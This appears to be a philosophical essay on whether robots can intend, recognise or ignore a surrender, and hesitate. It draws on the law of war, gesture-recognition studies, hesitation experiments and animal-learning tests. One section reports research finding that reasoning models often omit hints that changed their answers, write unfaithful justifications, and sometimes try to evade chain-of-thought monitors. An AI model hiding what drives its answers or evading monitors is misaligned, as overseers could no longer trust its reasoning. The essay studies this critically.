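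Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies to several arguments of this kind, including theirs. She argues that something without *phenomenal consciousness* could have beliefs, desires and intentions, and could act on them. A creature is phenomenally conscious if being that creature feels like something. In one of her examples, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and takes her passport when she travels to Zurich, but the belief doesn't feel like anything. In another, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, and this desire need not feel like anything either. When Ambre raises her arm, the arm may feel heavy, but her intention to raise it has no feeling of its own.

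Her examples all concern conscious people, so they show only that particular states can go unfelt in someone who feels other things. Searle thought that intentionality and consciousness are linked, and he could accept everything she says about Thea. But he would then have to explain what Thea's other feelings contribute to her wanting the marker. Semler's account is simpler, because Thea's desire seems to count as a desire for a marker just because it sends her to look for one.

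Purves and colleagues also concede that a future landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary one, because only the future mine would choose whom to kill. If it does choose, it does so because of something about the victim, such as his uniform, and that looks like acting on a consideration. If it doesn't really choose, it is a tool, and the reasons that matter are those of the people who laid it.

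Their sociopath is still a fair comparison for the planning robot. Suppose the robot can act for reasons. Then it shot one man to end a threat and gave his life no value. It spared the other because it recognised his face, and would have attacked a stranger in the same position. Neither reason was respect for human life, and we can say so without knowing whether the robot is conscious.

### What would change the verdict on the four robots

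On the strictest version of this view, none of the four robots intended anything in either scene. The scripted robot has no symbols connected with the man, no answer to "why?" and nothing to lose. Searle would also deny that the other three had intentions, because they differ from the scripted robot only in their programs and sensors. He held that no new program could give a robot intentions, though new hardware might if it had the same powers as a brain. He left it to science to discover which powers those are.

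The robots would fare differently on Anscombe's test. The **rule-following robot** could report which rule it had applied, and the **habit-trained robot** could report that shooting had the highest stored value. Those are causes of their actions, and neither robot represents a result that could serve as its reason. The **planning robot** does represent such a result, the end of the threat. If it also had a stored plan that both guided its arm and supplied its answers, it would know what it was doing in much the way Anscombe described, and it would be reasonable to say that it meant to shoot the first man and spare the second.

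Barandiaran and his colleagues would still refuse to call the robot an agent, since it would go on existing whatever it did. They would change their minds only if engineers gave it a body that fell apart unless the robot kept renewing it. Even the rule-following robot might then count as an agent, as a bacterium does, but it would still not have meant to kill anyone.

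## What a robot must grasp before it can ignore a surrender

A robot can ignore a surrender only if it has registered it as a surrender. If a woman throws away a letter because she takes it for an advertisement, she has ignored an advertisement, not the letter. So the charge that ED-209 ignored Kinney's surrender also credits the robot with recognizing that he was surrendering.

People also use "ignore" more loosely. If a captain never noticed the signs of a storm, an inquiry may still say he ignored them, because it was his job to notice them. The inquiry is then blaming him without describing his state of mind. People who say in this sense that a robot ignored a surrender are mostly blaming those who built it or sent it out.

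### Failing to stop, not bothering to stop and refusing to stop

Three lifeguards stay in their chairs while a swimmer waves for help. The first is looking the other way and fails to help him. The second sees him, knows what the waving means and can't be bothered to get up. The third recognises him as a man she hates and decides to let him drown.

Philosophers call leaving something undone on purpose an *intentional omission*. The lifeguard who refuses to help clearly does this, unlike the one looking away. The lazy one is harder to classify because she may never have decided anything. Randolph Clarke holds that an intentional omission normally involves a relevant intention, such as an intention to stay in the chair. Carolina Sartorio thinks it can be enough that the person considered acting and did not form an intention to act. On either account, the planning robot could intentionally fail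 to spare a man, because it compares holding fire with firing and chooses to fire. But it would also have to know what it was leaving undone, just as the lazy lifeguard has to know that somebody needs help.

A person may also not bother to check whether an enemy has surrendered. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, a study of surrender and autonomous weapons, remarks that soldiers are sometimes negligent about this and perhaps do not even try to find out. A soldier who suspects a surrender and avoids looking has made a choice, whereas a robot whose program always switches off its camera for the last five seconds of a countdown has not, though its programmer may have.

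An attacker can also recognize a surrender too late. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, give the example of an anti-aircraft crew that fires at one plane and raises its hands seconds before another attacks. The second pilot might understand the surrender perfectly and still be unable to stop, in which case he would have failed to spare the crew but would not have ignored their surrender.

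### Three intentions behind a pair of raised hands

On Sparrow's analysis, a soldier who surrenders has three intentions. He intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control. He intends to signal this, so that the enemy will perceive it. And he intends to signal it in such a way that an enemy who failed to perceive it would be negligent or unreasonable. A man who slips his rifle into a ditch and hides has at most the first intention. If he whispers "I give up" during a bombardment, he may have the second as well. He normally needs something like raised hands in plain view to carry out the third.

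The third intention matters because surrendering resembles promising. In the right circumstances, saying "I promise" makes a promise rather than describing one. Similarly, Sparrow argues, a soldier who signals surrender and means to stop fighting has thereby surrendered and is no longer a legitimate target. The signal therefore has to be one that the enemy cannot reasonably miss. The Russians who surrendered to remote-controlled robots could count on a human operator to understand their signals, whereas a soldier facing an autonomous robot would have to guess which signals it had learned to recognize.

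Jasutis and colleagues point out that there is no definitive list of signs of surrender. A tank commander might turn the main gun away and have the crew climb out. A pilot might announce a surrender by radio, drop the plane's weapons and lower its landing gear, but no signal for aircrew is universally accepted. Even the white flag traditionally means only that one side wants to talk. At Goose Green, in the Falklands War, a British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they took for a surrender under a white flag, and enemy fire killed them. Accounts differ, but apparently one group of Argentine soldiers was trying to surrender and another was not.

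Raised hands can also mean things other than surrender. *Robotic Nonprehensile Object Transportation with a Hanging Tray* (2026) describes a robot that steers towards a person with a raised hand. The researchers trained its camera software on pictures in which a hand counted as raised if either wrist was above the average height of the nose, eyes and ears. *FR-GESTURE* (Foteinos, Angelidis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of signals for rescue robots in which two raised hands mean "I need help", and the robot passes the message to a command centre. Both responses suit the robots' jobs, but neither robot would recognise a surrender, however reliably it detected the hands.

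### When the surrender may be a trick

Feigning surrender in order to attack is a form of *perfidy*, the abuse of an enemy's respect for the laws of war. A robot that has to allow for it must recognise the signal and also judge whether the man means it. The planning robot's formula can show how the two judgments interact. In the shooting scene, an ended threat was worth +5 and a renewed one −5. Suppose the designers add a penalty *L* for killing a man whose surrender is genuine, and let *q* be the probability that he is pretending and will attack again. Then:

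score for firing = 5 − (1 − q) × L

score for holding fire = 5 × (1 − q) − 5 × q = 5 − 10q

If *L* is 0, the robot fires whenever there is any chance of a trick. If *L* is 10, it fires only when it estimates that the surrender is more likely false than genuine. If *L* is 90, it holds fire until the estimated probability of a trick passes 0.9. A penalty this high protects people who really surrender but makes the robot easy to fool.

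An enemy who knew this could raise his hands whenever the robot had him in its sights and pick up his rifle once it had moved on. Sparrow thinks a robot could recognise the trick if the man opened fire straight away, but would have trouble when he raised his hands again. It would have to be confident that the first surrender was false and that he intended the same trick again. He might also be innocent, because Sparrow thinks a man who surrenders with no soldiers near enough to take him prisoner is within his rights to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time.

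False surrenders also endanger people who had no part in them, because each one raises *q* in the formula for the next person who surrenders. In 2001 the head of the Sri Lankan army said that Tamil Tiger fighters often mixed suicide bombers with people who were surrendering, so few of his soldiers would risk taking prisoners. Jasutis and colleagues also describe the 2003 Iraq war, when Iraqis pretended to surrender in at least two ambushes and then fired on US Marines. Afterwards American soldiers were far more likely to shoot people who surrendered in the wrong way.

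### What Article 41 requires

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This includes anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", as long as he does nothing hostile and doesn't try to escape. The protection covers a person who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight, so an attacker can't excuse himself just by saying he didn't notice.

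What an attacker should recognise depends on what he can find out. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, contrasts a soldier clearing a trench, who can look straight at a wounded man and hear him scream, with a pilot overhead, who can do neither. In answer to critics of autonomous weapons, he argues that the wording of Article 41 requires attackers to recognise a clear expression of an intention to surrender, not to read minds. He thinks machines can reliably recognise patterns such as laying down arms and raising the hands. But his evidence that some weapons already do so is weak, because it consists of claims about South Korean defence systems.

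Wood is right that the law doesn't require a robot to read minds. The condition about hostile acts also lets a robot respond to some tricks by watching what the man does. But somebody still has to work out which signs clearly express an intention to surrender in a particular place, and that was much of Sparrow's worry.

A robot could therefore also comply with Article 41 without any idea of what a surrender is. The rule-following robot would need only some more rules, such as one against firing at anyone who has dropped his weapon and raised his hands. If it lacked those rules and killed a man who was surrendering, the attack might be unlawful even though the robot had not ignored his surrender. The legal duty would belong to the people who used the robot because, as Wood says, the law imposes obligations on belligerents, not on their equipment.

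### Five explanations of one shot

Suppose a robot shoots a man who has raised his hands. At least five things may have happened inside the robot, and an experimenter could tell them apart by repeating the scene with one detail changed.

| What happened | What to change | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The robot missed the gesture | Improve the light or move the man closer | It now holds fire |
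| It detected the gesture but attached no meaning to it | Try other signs of surrender, and meaningless gestures that are just as visible | It records each movement correctly but treats them all alike |
| It recognised the surrender but gave it no weight | Reward it for sparing people who surrender | It spares him without any new training in what surrender looks like, whichever sign he uses |
| It judged the surrender feigned | Make a trick much less likely, for example by letting the robot see that he has no weapon within reach | It holds fire, although the reward is the same |
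| It understood the surrender and rejected it | Remove its reason for refusing, such as an order to take no prisoners | It holds fire, although clearer proof that he was sincere had made no difference |

A single result can mislead because better light might reveal both the man's hands and that he has no hidden weapon, so the experimenter would have to vary the two separately. The test for a feigned surrender also works only if a small chance of a trick remains. A robot that judged the surrender false will hold fire once that chance is low enough, whereas one that gives surrender no weight will keep firing as long as there is any chance.

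Of the four robots, the scripted one missed the gesture and would have missed it in any lighting. The rule-following and habit-trained robots may have detected the dropped gun, but neither attached any meaning to it.

The planning robot lowered its estimate of the danger when the man dropped his gun. That could show only that it rates unarmed people as less dangerous. To find out whether it recognises surrender, the experimenter could have him raise his hands and leave the gun in its holster, or shout that he gives up. If those signs also lowered the estimate, the robot would be tracking his intention to stop fighting, and we could correctly say that it ignored his surrender. Ignoring a surrender is closer to not bothering with it than to refusing it. To refuse, a robot would have to treat the surrender as a reason to spare him and then decide against it, which none of the four did.

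### How well machines recognise gestures and intentions

In 2015, Sparrow saw no reason in principle why a robot could not recognise surrender, but he expected this to remain difficult for "perhaps the next several decades". *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) was more optimistic, and included basic signs of surrender among recognition problems that ranged from "easy to difficult, but not impossible".

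Machines now detect known gestures well in good conditions. Foteinos and colleagues photographed seven people making twelve gestures at distances of about one to seven metres. Their best network scored 96.42 per cent on new pictures of people it had seen in training, on a measure that counts both missed and mistaken detections. On a person it had never seen, it scored 87.73 per cent, and three other networks fell to between 40 and 66 per cent. The participants wore ordinary clothes at a university, so the gestures of soldiers in helmets and smoke would probably be harder to detect. These scores fall short of near perfection, the strictest of three standards Sparrow considers for a robot. The other two are that it do as well as soldiers actually do, or as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort.

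Knowing what a gesture means is a separate problem. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (2025) found that models without special training failed to understand what pedestrians' gestures meant for traffic. In *IntentVLM*, Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) report much better results on everyday scenes, with a system that answered five-option multiple-choice questions about what people in short videos were doing and why. It was correct 85.15 per cent of the time, against 78.49 per cent for humans.

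The questions came from *IntentQA* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues had found that an older language model could answer 51.55 per cent correctly without seeing the videos, when guessing would give 20 per cent, so some of the answers are predictable from the wording. When they replaced a wrong option with one that fitted the scene better, their best system dropped from 64.81 to 59.65 per cent, while people dropped only from 78.49 to 76.15. Rahimi and colleagues also found that performance fell sharply when their system had to describe the intention without any options to choose from. A robot on a battlefield would have no list of options unless its designers gave it one. Rahimi and colleagues also assume that the person in the video is not being deceptive, which leaves out feigned surrender.

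Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, came close to testing the difference between failing to detect something and detecting it without attaching meaning to it. The best of their 27 models answered 57.26 per cent of questions about movement and purpose in real videos correctly, while people averaged 90.62 per cent. For 200 of the questions, the researchers then tested whether seven models could detect something in the video that the answer depended on. Six models got between 70.5 and 86 per cent of these easier questions right, at least 32.5 percentage points more than on the original questions. These models had often detected what they needed and still answered the original question wrongly. The smallest model did about equally badly on both sets, so its main problem was detecting what was in the video.

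Gu and colleagues tested models from 2025, including GPT-5, and later models may do better. Sparrow's forecast already looks too pessimistic about detecting a clear, familiar signal. It may still be right about false surrenders and unfamiliar signs, because none of these experiments tested robots on either.

### Recognising an intention without having one

A machine can apparently recognise an intention without having it, just as a doctor can recognise measles without having it. The system built by Rahimi and colleagues treats a person's intention as a hidden variable. One model generates several goals that would explain the video, and another selects the one that fits best. The system may output "make coffee" without planning to make any itself. Searle would object, as he did with the Chinese Room, that it only matches symbols, but that objection applies to its understanding of anything,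 not just intentions.

People may recognise others' intentions by using their own ability to plan. Rahimi and colleagues based their two-step design on the idea that the brain imagines what might happen next and then works back to the other person's intention. Even if this is how people do it, a guard can work out that a prisoner plans to escape without planning an escape himself; at most, he needs to be able to make plans.

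The third intention in a surrender is harder for a robot to grasp, because the man is trying to place his enemy under an obligation. A robot could still recognise this, much as an anthropologist can know which foods a religion forbids without feeling bound by the rule. It could know that human rules make it wrong to shoot someone whose hands are raised, and could predict who would object if it did. It could therefore recognise all three of the man's intentions without having any intentions of its own.

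To ignore him, the robot must also be pursuing something that his surrender gave it reason to stop. A security camera that recognised every surrender in front of it would not be ignoring any of them, because it isn't pursuing anything.

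## What a hesitation shows, and what people read into it

A woman who stops at a shop door has hesitated only if she stops because she is undecided about going in, not because the door is stuck. In *Terminator 3* the audience sees a machine stop short of a killing, and most people will infer that it stopped because it was undecided.

### Seeing minds in moving shapes

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 students a film of about two and a half minutes in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They had cut the shapes out of cardboard and moved them a little between exposures, as the animators of *RoboCop* later moved ED-209. They asked the students only to write down what happened. All but one described living beings, usually people, and even the student who described geometric shapes called the large triangle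 "he" towards the end. Another wrote that a girl (the disc) starts to go into a room to get away from a fight, then "hesitates and finally goes in".

A second group of 36 students, whom the researchers told to treat the shapes as people, largely agreed about motives. Thirty-three said that the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection. Heider and Simmel point out that nobody could infer this motive just from seeing a disc move into a rectangle. The students inferred it from the events around the disc, chiefly the fight between the triangles. A third group watched the film backwards. Nearly all of them still saw people, but their stories varied much more. In one, the disc had come to kill the large triangle in his prison cell. Viewers also interpret the Terminator's stop largely from what happens around it. The machine stops while Connor is urging it to choose, so they naturally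 assume his plea is the cause.

It is less certain why people do this so readily. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe an evolutionary explanation by the psychologist Justin Barrett. An ancestor who mistook a wind-blown bush for a predator lost very little, but mistaking a predator for a bush could be fatal. If Barrett is right, the tendency helped our ancestors survive even though it often led them to see minds that weren't there, so a strong impression that a robot is hesitating would be poor evidence that it is.

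But people don't always see minds in robots. For *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues gave 106 Italian speakers 34 short photo stories about a humanoid robot called iCub. For each story, participants moved a slider between a mechanical explanation, such as a malfunction, and a mental one, such as curiosity. The average score was 40.73 on a scale from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental). Averages for individual stories ranged from 10.07 to 78.16, although the robot and its facial expression were the same in every story. Of the 89 participants who knew nothing about robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations overall and 27 towards mental ones.

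Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes take the intentional stance towards a robot. Their main statistical test was easy to pass because it compared the average score with 0, the lowest possible score. The variation in scores between stories is better evidence, but someone who picks "curious" over "badly calibrated" may only be choosing the more convenient description. The researchers acknowledge that people may treat robots merely as if they had mental states. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) later validated a version of the questionnaire for measuring how much individuals differ in their tendency to take this stance.

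### Pauses built to look like doubt

Engineers have a practical reason to study hesitation. When two people reach for the same tool, one usually pauses and draws back, and the other takes it. A robot that shares a workbench with people could settle such conflicts the same way if the people understood its movements.

Moon, Parker and colleagues (2011), in *Did you see it hesitate?*, recorded people's arms as they reached for something and drew back, sometimes hesitating. They then programmed a robot arm to reproduce the movements. The 86 people who watched and scored recordings of both arms recognised the hesitations in both. Moon (2012), in *What should a robot do?*, reduced these movements to a pattern of acceleration that a robot could follow whenever a person got in its way. The robot looked hesitant both to people who watched it and to people who worked beside it. But compared with an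 abrupt stop, the gesture made no significant difference to their opinion of the robot or to how well they worked together.

A later design, which generated hesitations in response to what the person was doing, had more effect. Moon's *Negotiating with robots* (2017) reports that it settled conflicts faster and significantly improved the results of the shared task. *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts* (2021) also reports positive results from an experiment that compared such gestures with simply stopping. A person can learn from these gestures that the robot has detected the conflict and may give way. But a robot can follow a pattern of acceleration without being undecided about anything, and it could perform the same gesture in an empty room, as Ryle's boy practises his parody of a wink in front of a mirror.

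A pause alone can change how people see a robot. In an experiment by Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, 40 people watched a robot arm carry a cup along the same path four times, quickly or slowly and with or without a pause. The pause made the robot seem less confident and less competent. In an earlier round, 61 other people had described the arm in their own words. Some called it "deliberate", which suggests ability, and some "hesitant", which suggests a lack of it, but Zhou and colleagues found it hard to separate the two groups of words. Longer pauses can also make a robot seem more hesitant. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026), 55 people compared pairs of robot movements, and 36 judged the one with longer pauses more hesitant, while 5 chose the one with shorter pauses.

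People can also read meaning into movement that nobody designed to be expressive. *ELEGNT* (2025) reports that some participants saw attention and intention in a robot that made only the movements its task required. One of them complained that the robot "does not seem to care" whether a man drank his water. In *It was Tragic* (2025), most people who saw a robot switch off in the ordinary way used words such as "lifeless" or "dying". An audience would probably see the Terminator's shutdown as a sacrifice even if an overloaded circuit had caused it.

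People also interpret the time that a chatbot takes to reply. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), people rated answers that began after 2 seconds as less thoughtful than answers that began after 9 or 20. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that people took slower answers as a sign of deliberation, but warns that very long waits may look like inefficiency. Their interpretation also depends on the chatbot's manner. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), users of an emotionally supportive chatbot felt that it was pausing to think about them, whereas users of an expert one described something more mechanical. In spoken conversation, the effect can reverse. Most participants in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) preferred the system that replied fastest.

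### Why close decisions take longer

If a pause comes from deciding, its length should depend on the decision. Psychologists often explain how with the *drift-diffusion model*, which Roger Ratcliff applied to human memory in 1978. The model represents the evidence for two options as a single running total that starts at 0. The total drifts towards the option that the evidence favours, but random noise pushes it up and down. The decider picks one option if the total first reaches the threshold at +*a*, and the other if it first reaches the threshold at −*a*.

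The drift, *v*, is the average change in the total per unit of time. It is large when the evidence is clear and close to 0 when the options are nearly equal. If *s* is the size of the noise, the probability of reaching the threshold that the evidence favours is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av/s^2}}$$

The average total at the moment of decision is therefore *a* × *P* − *a* × (1 − *P*), which simplifies to *a* tanh(*av*/*s*²). Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. Since the total moves by *v* per unit of time on average, dividing by *v* gives the mean decision time:

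$$T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{av}{s^2}\right)$$

Let *a* and *s* both be 1. With clear evidence (*v* = 2), the mean decision time is about 0.48 and the decider picks the favoured option 98 per cent of the time. With weak evidence (*v* = 0.2), the mean time is about 0.99 and the decider picks the favoured option only 60 per cent of the time. A more cautious decider can set the thresholds further apart. If *a* is 2 and the evidence is equally weak, the mean time rises to 3.8 and the decider picks the favoured option 69 per cent of the time.

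The model fits many human decisions, including ones about what people want. In 2010 Ian Krajbich and colleagues asked hungry students to choose between pairs of snacks and recorded where they looked. The students looked back and forth between the snacks. A version of the model predicted their choices and how long they took by making the total drift towards the snack they were looking at.

But a very simple machine fits the model too. Suppose an engineer gives the rule-following robot a noisy sensor for whether the man on the ground is moving. The program adds up the readings, and the robot lowers its arm if the total reaches +1 and strikes if it reaches −1. This robot will pause longer when the man's movements are ambiguous, and an observer could easily think it was struggling with the choice, even though nothing in the running total represents what a blow would do to him.

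The computer scientist Leslie Lamport made a more general point in *Buridan's Principle*, named after the donkey that starves midway between two piles of hay. He argued that no device can guarantee a choice between two options within a fixed time if the choice depends on something that varies continuously. Engineers know this problem from circuits that register which of two electrical signals arrived first. When the signals arrive almost together, the circuit can hang between its two states for an unusually long time, even though it isn't deliberating.

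A functionalist could object that if people's choices fit the same equation, keeping a running total may be part of weighing options. If so, the inputs to that total are what matter. The students' totals reflected how much they would like to eat each snack, whereas the robot's total reflects only whether the man is moving.

### Rats at a junction and an undecided dolphin

Psychologists in the 1930s noticed that a rat at a junction in a maze often stops and looks one way and then the other before it chooses. They called this *vicarious trial and error* because the rat seemed to be trying out the paths in its head, though they had no way of checking this at the time.

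In *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal at a Decision Point*, Adam Johnson and David Redish (2007) examined what a rat's brain represents when the rat pauses at a junction. They recorded from the hippocampus, a part of the brain in which many cells fire only when the animal is in a particular place. By comparing the activity of many such cells, they could work out which place the hippocampus represented at each moment. This was usually where the rat was, but during the pauses the represented place moved ahead of the rat, down one path and then the other. It moved ahead more than it moved behind, which suggests that the rat was representing where it might go rather than remembering where it had just been.

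The recordings are much better evidence of weighing options than the turning of the rat's head, but they don't show that the rat compared what it would find at the end of each path, or that such a comparison settled its choice. The pause may not be essential. In 2020 Kenneth Kay and colleagues found that activity in the hippocampus switched between representing two possible paths about eight times a second while rats were running towards a fork. An animal can evidently represent its options without standing still, so a robot that strikes without pausing may still have considered sparing its victim.

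Other experiments gave animals a way to report doubt. In 1995 David Smith and colleagues trained a dolphin to press one paddle when it heard a tone of 2,100 hertz and another when the tone was lower. A third paddle let it skip the trial and go on to an easier one. The dolphin skipped mostly when the tone was only slightly below 2,100 hertz, where it made the most mistakes. It also slowed down and wavered between the paddles at these tones. Rhesus monkeys later behaved similarly when they had to judge how densely dots filled a box on a screen. People did too, and said they skipped trials because they felt unsure.

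Critics offered a simpler, associative explanation, that the animals had only learned which response earned the most reward for each tone or picture. Suppose the habit-trained robot took the dolphin's place and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.7 for skipping. For an easy tone, the stored value of the correct paddle approaches 1. For a tone the robot gets right only half the time, the values of both paddles settle near 0.5, below the 0.7 for skipping. The robot will therefore skip the hard tones and answer the easy ones, although nothing in it represents its own uncertainty.

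In 2006 Smith and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving feedback only after a block of several trials, so that the animals couldn't link a reward to a particular picture. One of two monkeys still skipped the hard trials. That counts against the associative explanation for this monkey, but not for the dolphin, which got feedback straight away. Being unsure what a tone is also differs from being unsure what to do. A soldier may be certain that the man in front of him has surrendered and still hesitate over whether to obey an order to shoot him.

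### Why a machine might stop

A machine can stop for reasons that no animal has, such as network delay. If a robot gets its commands by radio and the signal is slow, it stands still until the next command arrives. A Ukrainian ground robot also stands still if its operator can't decide what to do, but then it is the operator who is hesitating.

A programmer can also add the pause deliberately, as the scripted robot's programmer did, either for effect or for a practical reason such as letting the arm stop vibrating. Because people prefer some delays to others, a chatbot's designer may add one to make the answers seem more considered.

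Conflicting rules produce something that looks far more like indecision. In Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround* (1942), two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. Speedy has a rule to obey orders, which is weak here because the men gave the order casually. It also has a rule to protect itself, which its makers strengthened because it was so expensive. The danger grows as Speedy approaches the pool. At a certain distance the two rules balance, and Speedy circles the pool for hours. The balance of the rules explains every step it takes, though it might seem torn between duty and fear. It never compares the results of going on with those of turning back.

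Searching among options comes closest to what people usually mean by hesitating. A chess program such as Stockfish looks several moves ahead, picks the best move so far, and then looks further. It spends longer if its choice keeps changing. Because this delay occurs when the program has not settled on a move, it is reasonable to call the program undecided. The planning robot also searches during its two-second pause, recalculating what each option is worth.

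### Does a language model's reasoning decide its answer?

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which leaves a transcript of the pause. The transcript may run to thousands of words, in which the model tries an approach, writes "wait" and starts again. If such a model controlled a robot that hesitated with its arm raised, one could apparently read the transcript to find out what happened during the pause.

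Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that models wrote longer reasoning for the problems that took people longer. This similarity shouldn't be given too much weight, because the drift-diffusion model also takes longer over harder choices. It matters more whether the answer depends on what the model wrote.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note giving a professor's supposed answer. When the hint made a model change its answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. When the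 models left the hint out, they wrote elaborate arguments for answers they would not have given without it. This reasoning was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned the hint, so brevity doesn't explain the omission.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same fault without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. If a model answers yes to both and argues for each answer, it has probably fitted at least one argument to an answer it was already inclined to give. GPT-4o-mini showed this pattern in 13 per cent of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it wrote out its reasoning first, in 0.04 per cent. The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible, because a model may answer such pairs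 consistently and still not mention a hint.

A hint also makes the reasoning unnecessary, since the model can copy the answer. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the hints harder to use, so that a model had to reason before it could follow them. The models then revealed what they were doing far more often. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Paul Bogdan and colleagues replaced single sentences in a model's reasoning and let the model continue from there many times. Most sentences had little effect on the final answer, but some had a large effect, especially those where the model made a plan or revised an earlier step.

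*Reasoning Theater* (2026) brings these findings together by decoding the answers of two large models from their internal activity while they were still writing. On easy factual questions, the answer was often present near the start, but the models kept reasoning as if they had not reached it. On hard scientific questions, it emerged later. The models mostly reversed themselves in responses where their internal answer also shifted a good deal. So "wait" may mark real indecision on a hard problem, while much of a model's reasoning on an easy one is closer to a scripted pause. These results come from only two models, and a different training method could change them.

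### Four checks on a pause

An experimenter who can repeat a scene has four ways to find out whether a pause comes from weighing options.

| Cause of the pause | Is it longer when the options are close? | Does the machine represent the alternatives? | Does interrupting it change the choice? | Does it vanish when one option is removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network delay | No | No | No | No |
| Written-in pause | No | No | No | No |
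| Conflicting rules | Often | Only as competing commands | Sometimes | Yes |
| Search among options | Yes, if the search stops once one option is clearly ahead | Yes, with their expected results | Yes, if the lead changes during the search | Yes, if the program skips the comparison |

The length of the pause is the easiest thing to measure, but it can mislead in both directions. Speedy and a hanging circuit pause longest when the alternatives are most evenly balanced, though neither weighs them. The planning robot does weigh its options, but it might work through all of them every time and take two seconds however close the scores are.

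To find out whether the machine represents the alternatives, researchers have to look inside it, as Johnson and Redish did with their rats. An engineer can read the planning robot's memory directly and see a predicted result beside each option. In Speedy's case she would find two commands of equal strength and no prediction about either. This is the most useful check for telling a search from a conflict of rules, but it isn't enough on its own, because a program could list the alternatives and then select an action without using the list.

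Interrupting the robot tests for that possibility. Suppose the experimenter forces the planning robot to act half a second after it raises its arm. It hasn't finished the new calculation and striking is still the leading option, so it strikes. Given the full two seconds, it spares the man, so what happened during the pause changed the outcome. The scripted robot would lower its arm either way, only sooner if interrupted. Bogdan and colleagues did something similar when they altered a model's reasoning partway through. An interruption that makes no difference is harder to interpret, since a person who thinks a decision over often ends up with the option he favoured at the start.

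The experimenter could remove an option by locking the robot's arm so that it can't strike. The robot's sensors have to register the lock, because otherwise the robot could still be choosing between striking and sparing. Once they register it, the robot has no choice left to make, so if it still holds the pose for two seconds, the pause has some other cause.

By these four checks, only the planning robot hesitated. The scripted robot would fail all four. So would the rule-following robot, because a rule fixes its pause at two seconds, and the rules that stop and then lower its arm never conflict. The habit-trained robot compares the stored values of its actions, but it does so in an instant. It then pauses because freezing has the highest value, so it has already chosen when the pause begins.

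The Terminator stops only once, so nobody can run the checks on it. The film shows that it is under two commands and that Connor is arguing with it, which fits either a search among options or a deadlock like Speedy's. We would need to see the scene again with Connor silent to tell which it was.

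## Behavioural tests that separate a goal from a script

A hungry rat that presses a lever and gets food may be pressing it to get the food, or it may press out of habit whenever it sees the lever, without expecting anything to follow. Psychologists who study animal learning have devised behavioural tests to tell the two apart, and most of these tests would work on a robot too.

### Two conditions for a goal-directed act

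A man puts a coin in a vending machine because he knows the coin will get him a bar of chocolate and because he wants one. If he learned the machine was empty, or had just eaten three bars, he would walk past. The British psychologist Anthony Dickinson built his account of goal-directed action on these two conditions. *GOALIATH*, which presents a rival theory, uses Dickinson and Cecilia Heyes's names for them. An act meets the *belief criterion* if the agent knows how the act relates to the outcome, and the *desire criterion* if the agent wants that outcome.

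*Actions and Habits* (2018) matches each criterion to a test. To test for desire, experimenters change the value of the outcome and see whether the behaviour changes with it. To test for belief, they have to show that the behaviour changed because of the link between the act and that outcome, since a rat that feels sick might press a lever less often simply because it is doing less of everything.

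One solution is to teach the animal two actions with different rewards. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a design in which a rat presses a lever for food pellets and pulls a chain for sugar solution. The experimenters then let it have as much of one reward as it wants. If the rat knows what each action brings, it should less often perform the action that earned that reward and keep performing the other.

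### Rats and spoiled food

Christopher Adams and Dickinson published the first successful experiment of this kind in 1981. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports that hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then gave some of the rats pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. Other rats got the pellets and injections at separate times, so they did not come to dislike the food. When both groups got the lever back, the rats that now disliked the pellets pressed it less.

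The lever produced no food during this last stage. If it had, even a rat acting from habit could have pressed, tasted the pellet, disliked it and gradually stopped. Without new feedback, the rats must have combined what they already knew, that the lever brought pellets and that the pellets were now disgusting. Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*.

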